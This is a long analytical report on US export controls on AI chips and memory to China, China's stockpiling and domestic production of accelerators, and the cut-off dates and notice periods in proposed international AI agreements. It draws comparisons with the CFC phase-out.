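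Nvidia had expected to sell them many more. It first warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion, then recorded $4.5 billion, for H20 stock it could not sell and supplies it had committed to buy. Companies value stock at what it cost them, so the finished chips would have sold for more than that. Nvidia was left with much of the stock it had built for China because the control came without notice.

### A reversal in Washington and discouragement in Beijing

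In July 2025, Nvidia said the US government had assured it of new licences for the H20. In August, President Trump said the company would pay the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China.

By then the Chinese government was discouraging purchases. On 31 July its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had "back doors" that would let outsiders control them. News organisations reported in August that officials were urging Chinese companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. Nvidia's H20 sales fell to about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, roughly 1% of the figure for early that year.

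The US had just stopped H20 sales without notice, so Chinese companies had reason to stock up once sales resumed. They bought few H20s, which suggests that pressure from their own government outweighed their fear of another US control, although rival Chinese chipmakers may also have taken some of the orders.

### The US terms for the H200

On 8 December 2025, Trump allowed H200 sales to China, but only to approved customers. The US government would take a 25% fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The rule that followed in January 2026 covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000, more than four times the October 2022 threshold, and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

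Besides limiting sales to China to half the volume sold in the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security set several conditions:

- Sales to China must not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test samples from each shipment there before export.
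- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.
- The exporter must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

The easier review applied only to exports from the United States. Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan, so an H200 had to pass through the US on its way to China to qualify. Exports to Chinese companies' sites in other countries still faced a presumption of denial.

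The US gave its reasons in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, argued that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". More Chinese companies would keep using American chips and the software written for them. The Chinese government seems to have expected the same effect and tried to limit it.

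### 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

By May 2026 the US had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Six months later about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. Beijing had let some chips into the mainland but not approved large imports. One source said that several major internet companies had each received about 10,000. Even if all ten approved firms had received that many, the total would be 100,000.

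US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so chips that arrived there legally already had an American licence and lacked only China's permission. Under the American volume limit, Nvidia could have sent 600,000 H200s to China only if it had shipped at least 1.2 million to customers in the United States.

The estimate of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. In the quarter to October 2026, the company shipped China $2.4 billion of Hopper data-centre products, the family that includes the H200. An H200 surely costs more than the weaker RTX Pro 5500, which averages about $11,700 in recent Chinese orders. Even at that price, the chips would be worth $7 billion, almost three times what Nvidia shipped in the quarter. Most of them may have arrived earlier, Nvidia may not yet have counted them as sold, or the sources may have overestimated the stock.

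Reuters' sources said that small quantities had also reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes, but did not say how many chips. Official approvals and company accounts therefore leave out some of the chips in use.

Demand on the mainland was high. By the end of October 2026, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. The price rose even though the US had legalised sales in the meantime and the chip was getting older. At the rate of progress that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, a chip that spends six months in a warehouse loses about a fifth of its performance relative to the best new one.

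### Why the Chinese government limited imports

In July 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 in total. For inference, or running trained models, Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese processors first.

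A government might refuse chips that its own companies want because buying domestic chips benefits other companies in the country. Suppose an H200 is worth $10,000 more to an internet company than a Chinese chip at the same price, and that each Chinese chip sold brings other Chinese companies $15,000 of benefit, because its maker gains revenue and experience and more programmers write software for it. The internet company ignores that benefit and buys the H200, which leaves China $5,000 worse off. But for training a large model, the H200 might be worth $40,000 more, and importing it would leave China $25,000 better off.

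The reported limits fit this reasoning, since they allowed imports where the H200's advantage was largest. In the 1980s, China's chemical ministry similarly feared that imported CFC substitutes would take its producers' customers.

The government also had reason to doubt that supplies would last. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Huo Jianguo, a former head of a research academy under China's commerce ministry. He describes a pattern in which Washington eases its controls for a while and then revokes the licences. Unreliable supply is a reason to avoid the chips, but it is also a reason to stockpile them. A company that can switch to Chinese hardware later should buy H200s while they are available. The risk for the government is that companies with plenty of H200s will put off switching,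 and that Chinese chipmakers will lose the orders they need to improve.

Beijing may have had other motives. Import approvals may have been useful in trade talks with the US, which had preceded the American permission. Chinese officials may also have disliked conditions that sent each shipment through an American laboratory and required lists of remote users. Reuters asked two ministries about the imports and neither replied, so the evidence for any of these motives comes from unnamed sources and the pattern of approvals.

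Whatever the reason, Beijing's policy left Chinese companies with a smaller reserve of chips than US rules allowed. Their buying in previous years suggests that they would have bought more if they could. A company's expectations determine how much it buys early only if its government lets it act on them.

### Three million less powerful cards

Chinese companies also placed large orders for a product that needed no American licence. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had together ordered over 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a total list price of more than $35 billion. Each card is less powerful than an H200, but the companies ordered five times as many cards as there were H200s in Hong Kong.

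As with the A800 in 2023, the cards were below the threshold, but buyers had reason to fear a tighter rule. The April 2025 letter had shown that the US could restrict such a product by adding a new criterion. Ordinary demand could also explain the orders, because companies that could not import enough H200s still needed other chips to run their models.

The $35 billion is also the value of orders, not deliveries. It is about a third of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres worldwide in the quarter to October 2026. Yet Nvidia assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China in its outlook for the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's summary of its filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Either Nvidia counts these cards in another part of its business, or it did not expect to deliver them soon.

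### Buying and renting chips outside China

A Chinese company can also use American chips in another country. It can buy them for a foreign subsidiary or rent computing time from a data centre there over the internet.

Buying through subsidiaries became easier in May 2025, when the US government announced that it would not enforce the wider chip rule of January 2025. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, this left an opening for about a year. Nobody has published how many chips Chinese firms acquired through it. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance that it would enforce the licence requirement for companies with Chinese headquarters, wherever they were located. But it let genuine data-centre operators keep using and servicing the chips they already had "until further notice" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

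Renting chips had been legal for much longer. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity over the internet was not an export under its rules, and confirmed this in 2014. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent chips to a Chinese customer even if shipping them to China required a licence.

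A new rule had been expected for some time, and shortly before its release The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that officials were completing it. CNN's sources said that the Commerce Department had resisted the restrictions while the Treasury secretary, the secretary of state and the US trade representative pushed for them. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), which carries CNN's account, also quotes Trump defending an earlier delay in acting against a Singapore data-centre company under investigation. He said that moving sooner could have caused a "blow-up with China". Such disagreements give buyers more lead time, even if nobody intends them to.

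### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security released its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. The rule restricts chips in two main ways.

Under the first restriction, an exporter needs a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The restriction also covers computing power for companies whose parent company is headquartered in one of these places. The bureau reviews applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

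A significant volume means more than 12 million in total processing performance. A data centre would pass that total with about 570 chips just under the January rule's limit of 21,000, or about 2,500 chips that only just met the 2022 threshold of 4,800. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), operators must add up the chips in linked data centres that share work as one system. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the rule by renting 500 chips at each of ten connected sites.

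Under the second restriction, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where the bureau sees an unusually high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American parent, are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The exemption gives American data-centre operators an advantage over local ones in those five countries, although they still need a licence to serve large Chinese customers.

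The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use factories in other countries, and it formally cancels most of the unenforced January 2025 rule.

Different parties have different amounts of time to adjust:

| Activity | Transition | Date |
|---|---|---|
| New exports and transfers | None | 19 November 2026 |
| Shipments already on their way | 30 days, under certain conditions | 19 December 2026 |
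| Data centres already serving large Chinese customers | 90 days to obtain a licence | 17 February 2027 |

Data centres that keep serving large Chinese customers without a licence after the 90 days "face future export restrictions", which could make it hard for them to buy more chips. Morrison Foerster thinks the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements are open to challenge. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so it could still change the terms.

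The 90 days protect existing customers only briefly. A Chinese company that signed a five-year rental contract in October 2026 has no right to the remaining years if the data centre fails to get a licence. Renting early is therefore much less useful than buying early, because a company cannot store computing time for use after the deadline. It can, however, train a model before the deadline and keep it afterwards. A fixed date in February therefore gives companies a reason to bring training forward, as long as their data centres have chips to spare.

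No public figures show whether Chinese companies rented more before the rule. Rental contracts are private and, unlike chip shipments, leave no customs record. Data-centre operators' quarterly accounts and utilisation rates could show a rush if they separated Chinese customers from others. A rise followed by a sharp drop in February would be good evidence of a rush, although the rule itself would cause some of the drop.

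Southeast Asian governments and operators prepared for the rule's effects before it came out. Malaysia said on 12 November that it was considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of high-performance chips. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expected demand for AI computing to fall in existing and planned data centres across the region. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026), a Korean report, describes both reactions. If Ong is right, countries that built data centres partly for Chinese customers will bear some of the cost of the control.

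### The three accounts, and what followed

The US Bureau of Industry and Security argues in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that without the rule, remote access in third countries would let companies get around the limits on shipping chips. China's commerce ministry said the measures undermined market rules and disrupted the global semiconductor supply chain. Nvidia warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026).

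On 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive after Jensen Huang's resignation, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China, including the H200. The US had therefore allowed Chinese companies to make purchases for about ten months, but Beijing's limits kept them from making full use of that time. The H200s in Hong Kong may still reach the mainland if the Chinese government approves them, but that could depend on whether Nvidia or its customers own them.

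Chen Jing, an analyst at a Chinese research institute, told Global Times that existing H20s and H200s could sustain Chinese companies' current operations for another six to twelve months. He did not say how many chips he based this estimate on, and it does not cover the larger clusters that companies would need to train their next models.

By 5 December the bureau had announced no further change to its AI chip controls, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026). But another control, now suspended, is due to return on 10 January 2027. Introduced in September 2025, it extends the bureau's restrictions on companies on the Entity List, such as Huawei, to any firm at least half owned by companies on the list. In November 2025 the bureau suspended the rule until 9 November 2026, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion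 of End-User Controls* (2026) then postponed its return to January.

Affiliates that are not on the list themselves have had fourteen months to buy American goods that may soon require a licence. Since they know the date, their orders should cluster before it, unless they expect the government to postpone it again.

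## What the stockpiles bought: time, dependence and domestic production

Chinese firms bought an estimated 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the US restricted it in December 2024. The stockpile gave Huawei enough memory for more than a million AI accelerators over about two years. By late 2026 little of the stockpile was left, and Chinese factories could replace only part of it.

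### How many accelerators the memory could supply

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) traces 11.4 million of the 13 million stacks directly to Samsung. Huawei's main accelerator in 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs if every stack ended up in a working one.

Epoch AI makes a more cautious estimate, assuming that Huawei got 80% of the stacks and that 80% of accelerators survive packaging, the step that joins the processor and its memory. By this estimate, Huawei had made about 610,000 910Cs with this memory by the end of 2025, along with 300,000 of the older 910B, which needs half as much. Together they used as much memory as 760,000 910Cs.

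| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| HBM stacks in China | 13 million |
| Huawei's share (80%) | 10.4 million |
| Stacks in working accelerators (80%) | 8.32 million |
| 910Cs they could supply, at eight stacks each | 1,040,000 |
| Already used, counted in 910Cs | 760,000 |
| 910Cs that Huawei could still make in 2026 | 280,000 |

The result is the difference between two much larger numbers, so it is sensitive to the assumptions. If Huawei got 70% of the stacks, it had enough left for 150,000 chips, and if it got 90%, for 410,000. Changing the packaging yield by ten percentage points has the same effect. If both figures were 70%, Huawei had enough left for about 36,000 chips, and if both were 90%, for about 556,000. The size of the stockpile matters just as much, because if China had only 10 million stacks, Huawei had enough left for 40,000 chips.

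On the central estimate, Huawei used almost three-quarters of its memory in little more than a year. At that rate the rest would have lasted about five months. Patel and colleagues had expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks smuggled memory provided enough for another 150,000 chips, although it calls that figure highly speculative. It models the stockpile as running out in 2026.

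Huawei also relied on foreign processors. Patel and colleagues report that it obtained more than 2.9 million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, from TSMC. That was enough for up to 1.45 million 910C chips, which contain two dies each. Huawei got the dies after the 2020 rule took effect, by evading it. According to Epoch AI, it used a shell company. Patel and colleagues expected the dies to run out by about June 2026, but thought that China's SMIC would have enough capacity by then to take over. Memory was much harder to replace than processor dies.

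### What Chinese factories could replace

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, produces ordinary memory on a large scale. In 2025 it could process about 250,000 silicon wafers a month, but by the end of that year it used only about 5,000 a month for HBM. SemiAnalysis, a research firm cited by Epoch AI, forecasts that CXMT will use 30,000 a month for HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

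Estimates of how many accelerators Chinese HBM could supply in 2026 differ widely:

| | Accelerators | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 250,000–300,000 | 2 million stacks from CXMT |
| Epoch AI | 240,000 | Huawei's share only, from CXMT and the smaller XMC |
| Freed and colleagues | about 600,000 | about 7 million HBM units, 70% of them usable |

Timing could explain much of the difference. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches each year's wafer figure only in December, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished accelerator. Without these assumptions, its estimate would be about four times as high.

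News from late 2026 supports the lower estimates. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) reports that only 20–30% of CXMT's output of HBM3E, a recent type of HBM, was usable. According to TrendForce, CXMT has since begun small-scale production, and the chip designers Cambricon and T-Head are testing the memory. But *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by 25 November. Huawei sells accelerators with HBM under its own name but does not disclose who makes the memory.

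Huawei made up for part of the shortage by designing an accelerator that doesn't need HBM. Epoch AI estimates its output for 2026 as follows:

| Accelerator | Memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 |

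Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei could not make even a million accelerators in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They underestimated how many it could sell with slower memory. But the 950PR has only half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, so it is better suited to processing a prompt than to generating the answer.

Counting chips also understates how much the stockpile contributed. Epoch AI puts the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Each Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of an H100, so the 950s account for about 540,000 of that total. The 910Cs must account for the other 340,000, or almost two-fifths. Chips that use Chinese HBM provide only about 14% of the total.

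Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM alone to support about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, slightly more than Huawei's output from all sources in 2026. The stockpile therefore covered about two of the four years between the US control and the point when Chinese memory might replace it. Even in 2028, that output would be about 1% of Nvidia's.

### How stored chips lose value

Finished accelerators keep working once installed, whereas stockpiled memory is used up as it is paired with processors. After the US stopped H20 sales in April 2025, several analysts expected China's stock to last about a year, according to Asia Times, which says Nvidia had delivered at least a million. The analysts must have meant chips not yet installed. In November 2026, a Chinese analyst was still counting on H20s, along with H200s.

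But stored chips do lose value relative to new ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the launch price of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubles only every 5.03 years, compared with 1.43 years for performance. The time it takes computing power per dollar to double is therefore

1 ÷ (1/1.43 − 1/5.03) = 2.0 years

Power consumption doubles only every 15 years, so computing power per watt doubles about every 1.6 years.

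Suppose a company buys a chip for $20,000 and stores it. Two years later, $10,000 buys the same computing power in a new chip, and after four years $5,000 does. The old chip also needs more electricity for the same work. If it draws one kilowatt including cooling, running it all year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour costs $700. The table assumes that the company would use either chip for four years, and ignores interest:

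| Years in storage | Same computing power bought new | Extra electricity for the old chip | Value of the old chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20,000 | – | $20,000 |
| 2 | $10,000 | $1,600 | $8,400 |
| 4 | $5,000 | $2,300 | $2,700 |
| 6 | $2,500 | $2,600 | nothing |

Chips in use also wear out. If 5% failed each year, 81% would still work after four years. Those chips would provide about a fifth of the computing power that their original price could buy by then, even before counting electricity.

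A CFC plant kept its value much better than AI chips do, because its product did not become outdated. When the Multilateral Fund agreed in 1999 to pay for closures, the plant's owner still had years of profit to lose. The owner of four-year-old chips would have far less future profit to give up in return for payment.

The example assumes that the company can buy a new chip, but many Chinese companies cannot. A shortage of new chips can raise the price of older ones, as it did for H200 servers. TrendForce reports that the price of a 910C board also rose during 2026, from about 90,000 yuan to more than 110,000, even though Huawei had released a successor.

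How fast a stored chip loses value depends on the controls, and loosening them can immediately make a stockpile worth less. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the performance gap between restricted and unrestricted chips at 23.6 times, and estimate that looser US rules could shrink it to 3.54 times. After four years, a top chip is about seven times slower than the newest one. With the larger gap, that older chip would still be more than three times as fast as the best unrestricted chip, but with the smaller gap it would be only half as fast.

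Memory can also lose value abruptly when chip designs change. Most of Huawei's stockpile consists of 16-gigabyte HBM2E stacks, while the 950DT needs faster stacks of at least 24 gigabytes. To use up the old memory, Huawei had to keep making the 910C.

### Reliance on Nvidia's software

Much AI software runs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Huawei released an equivalent, CANN, in 2018, but Epoch AI considers it years behind. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips.

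Adapting software to another company's chips is largely a one-off cost. If it costs $30 million, that comes to $30,000 per chip for a company that buys 1,000 Chinese chips and $300 per chip for one that buys 100,000. A company with a large reserve of Nvidia chips needs few others, so it has little reason to pay for the change, while a company that can't get enough Nvidia chips has to buy many Chinese ones, which makes the cost per chip small.

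China depends most on Nvidia chips for training. In *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, Li (2026) reports that Nvidia kept its lead in training even as Chinese suppliers took more than half of the domestic market. According to Tom's Hardware, China had to withdraw demands that companies train on domestic chips. Chen Jing, the analyst who estimated how long the H20s and H200s would last, told Global Times that training requires thousands of chips to work together reliably for months. The requirements for running a finished model are more flexible. In June 2026, Huawei and a unit of China Mobile tested Ascend chips for running models on a live telecom network.

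Companies prefer Nvidia for its hardware as well as its software. An Ascend 950 has about half the computing performance of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, so many buyers would choose Nvidia even if the software were equally good. Huawei's design choices are therefore better evidence that software matters than buyers' preference for Nvidia. Huawei made the 950's processor dies smaller, probably to reduce defects, but still used some of the limited area to support the way CUDA programs run.

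This dependence could also reverse. Chen expects Nvidia's software advantage to weaken once Chinese developers have adapted their models to domestic chips. Epoch AI describes a similar process, in which Chinese AI companies find faults in CANN, Huawei fixes them, and more companies can then use it. Epoch AI says Chinese companies still choose Nvidia when they can.

### Chinese chipmakers' growing share

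The research firm IDC counts the AI accelerators that suppliers ship in China. The table combines its figures from Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026) and TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026):

| | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million (55%) | 678,000 (34%) |
| Huawei | 812,000 (20%) | 572,000 (28%) |
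| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 (7%) | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 (3%) | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 (3%) | 4% |
| Whole market | about 4 million | about 2 million |

Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer accelerators in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Huawei shipped at most 270,000 more, enough to replace about half of the missing Nvidia chips by number, and other Chinese companies replaced some of the rest. The whole market was no larger than in an average half of 2025, although demand for computing was growing quickly, so limited supply probably held the market back.

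Still, Nvidia lost market share more slowly than some analysts had predicted. TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025) reports a Bernstein Research forecast that Huawei would have about half the market in 2026. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the company had "dropped to zero" in China, according to Tom's Hardware, but he may have meant licensed sales of its most powerful chips, while IDC's count may include weaker cards.

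Restricting foreign chips makes it harder to switch back to them later. Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, which would help pay for more factories and engineers. The companies that own those factories and employ those engineers would lose money if customers went back to Nvidia, and Beijing would have a larger industry to protect.

### Did the controls speed up Chinese production?

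Some analysts argue that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a market they could not have won on their own. Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein told Fortune (2025) that banning the H20 meant "effectively handing the AI market" to companies like Huawei and Cambricon. Cambricon's revenue rose about 44-fold to $402.7 million in the first half of 2025, although Rasgon described this as going from "tiny to small". *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* (Castellano, 2026) also argues that the controls created a protected market. Castellano bases the $70 billion figure on Chinese buyers' reported interest in six million Nvidia cards, not on confirmed orders.

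China was building this industry well before the US restricted AI chips. CXMT dates from 2016, according to SemiAnalysis, and a state investment fund set up in May 2024 put $2 billion into it. Many of the local governments that built computing centres in 2025 had implicit instructions to buy Chinese chips. Patel and colleagues believe that Beijing wants to control the whole supply chain, from silicon to AI models, and that recent history has made it unwilling to depend on foreign countries. The controls may therefore have strengthened an existing plan.

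Separating controls on finished chips from those on memory and tools makes the dispute easier to resolve. Restricting the H20 gave Chinese chipmakers more customers, but restricting HBM and lithography limited how many chips they could make. Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made more than five million 910Cs in 2026. Their forecast of 300,000 without enough HBM proved much too low, but the shortage clearly reduced Huawei's output by a lot.

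The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the controls are working because Huawei's computing output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even if Huawei made five times as many chips. This is good evidence that Huawei isn't catching up, but weaker evidence about whether the controls sped up Chinese production, because the percentage also falls when Nvidia grows faster.

Beijing limited imports of Nvidia's H20 and H200, which suggests that it would have supported domestic chips even if the US had not restricted finished ones. But by then the US had cut off supplies several times, and without those cutoffs Beijing might have been more willing to rely on Nvidia. The US controls probably brought Chinese chipmakers customers sooner but left them with fewer chips to sell.

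The two kinds of stockpile also had opposite effects on domestic production. Imported HBM went into Huawei's accelerators, which earned Huawei revenue and gave programmers a reason to learn its software. Stored Nvidia chips met demand that Chinese chips might otherwise have met.

Stockpiled chipmaking tools are most like the CFC plants because they can keep producing. CXMT expected the US to put it on the Entity List in 2024 and bought years' worth of equipment, according to Patel and colleagues. The listing didn't come, so CXMT could keep buying. When Japan and the Netherlands matched US tool controls six months late or not at all, Chinese chipmakers also had time to place rush orders with suppliers there.

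### Stockpiles, rare earths and bargaining

China's clearest source of bargaining leverage in 2025 was its control of rare earths, metals used in strong magnets. China cut off supplies of the metals and magnets to the United States. Patel and colleagues report that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Washington had to let Nvidia resume sales to China to restart the shipments. Lutnick had a reason to describe an unpopular decision as a necessary trade, but his statement still links the concession to rare earths more directly than any evidence links it to stockpiles.

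In Beccherle and Tirole's model, if both sides have equal bargaining power, China gains as much by worsening the American outcome if talks fail as by improving its own. But a stock of memory shrinks as factories use it, so the US can wait. A cut in rare earth supplies hurts American manufacturers until they find another source, so Washington is under pressure to reach a deal quickly.

Beijing's requests in the 2025 trade talks also show how little security the stockpile gave it. Chinese officials asked the US to relax its HBM controls, even though Huawei had not yet used up its imported memory. According to Patel and colleagues, the officials did not ask for more access to TSMC or for lithography tools. The HBM controls were still limiting Huawei's output in 2026. The US had agreed to sell finished chips, which kept Chinese companies reliant on Nvidia, but not the memory that would have helped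 Huawei make its own chips.

Rare earths may explain the H200 decision less well than the H20 one. President Trump allowed H200 sales after a summit with President Xi Jinping, but also after months of lobbying by Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The Commerce Department also wanted to keep Chinese companies using American technology.

Stockpiles may have made it easier for China to turn down chips. When Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 in the summer of 2025, Chinese companies had already received about a million H20s, and Huawei had enough foreign memory for several hundred thousand more accelerators. The only evidence for this explanation is the timing. By late 2026 the stockpiles protected Chinese companies much less, as was clear from the price of H200 servers.

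### Why nobody pays to close chip factories

No government has publicly offered to pay China to close AI chip factories, the way the Multilateral Fund paid it to close CFC plants. The fund was helping China meet its commitment under the Montreal Protocol to stop making CFCs, and China has made no such commitment on AI chips. The US also wants to keep making and selling AI chips, whereas industrialised countries had already given up most of their own CFC production.

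The price would also be far higher. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, according to Patel and colleagues, almost fifty times what the fund promised for all of China's CFC plants. If a fifth of the $12 billion in AI chip revenue that Huawei expects in 2026 is profit, ten years of lost profit would come to $24 billion. Beijing would probably ask for more, because it also values independence from the US. American politicians would find it hard to defend paying a rival that much when export controls cost the government little.

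Deciding what to close would also be difficult. SMIC makes phone processors as well as Ascend dies, and CXMT will use only about 9% of its wafers for HBM in 2026. Closing whole factories would deprive China of ordinary chips and memory. If only the AI lines were closed, inspectors would have to check what each production line makes, and the owners could later convert other lines to AI production.

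Finally, the fund helped CFC users switch to other chemicals, so countries could give up CFCs and still have refrigerators. The nearest equivalent for China would be a dependable supply of foreign accelerators. Selling the H200 was a small step in that direction, because each imported chip reduced Chinese companies' need for domestic ones. But while the fund had promised China ten years of payments, Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 less than a year after the US allowed the sales, and its interim chief executive did not explain why or say whether they would resume.

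## Baselines, cut-off dates and notice periods in proposed AI agreements

One government imposed the chip controls, so it could act without warning. An agreement among governments or companies would have to be negotiated, which would take longer, and the parties could keep building capacity in the meantime. Several published proposals set out what they would count and when their limits would start.

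### What the proposals count, and from when

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that works on the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit AI training worldwide. The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval for runs above 10²². The ban has no phase-in, and its limit is below what developers were already using. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the limit.

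Models trained before the treaty would stay legal, and developers could train them further with up to 10²³ operations. In mid-2025, 50 to 100 models were already above the main limit. The exemption would reward developers for finishing large training runs just before the treaty took effect, much as users could stock up on CFCs before a ban.

The draft also counts chips, using one Nvidia H100 as the unit. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a facility that inspectors can visit. Governments have 120 days from the treaty's start to find, list and gather these clusters, though owners keep their chips, and must update the list every 90 days. Countries that are behind in AI get no extra time and no equivalent of the Multilateral Fund. Their incentive to join is access to chips, which the coalition would normally refuse to sell to outsiders.

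*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes locating existing chips at a starting date through declarations and inspections, and monitoring them from then on. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines a ceiling on training with a chip registry and limits on chip production. Experts would revise the ceiling regularly, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computation. Under the agreement proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation.

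Two proposals from company leaders in November 2026 would not restrict existing chips. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation for the companies that build the most advanced models. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, opposes a general pause and wants the US to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. His plan includes a wait before a new model can help build the next one. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, puts the proposed legal wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has already adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

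The waiting period restarts with every new model, so a company can't avoid it by building early, except perhaps once, with a model already in use when the law takes effect. If each model helped build the next, a 90-day wait would allow at most four successive models a year, and a 14-day wait would allow at most 26.

The second proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) says AI companies would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his argument for using it as a shared measure for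 safety standards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that a company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

Since the next step depends on a milestone rather than a date, nobody can time a rush precisely. But companies could still stockpile chips while they waited and use them all once the limit rose.

They could also improve their models in ways that perplexity doesn't capture. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that downloadable models with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best downloadable models overall (range 35% to 75%). If this held for the leading companies, which Ivanov is unsure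 about, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The ozone treaty had a similar problem when limits on CFCs, and later on HCFCs, increased demand for substitutes it did not yet restrict.
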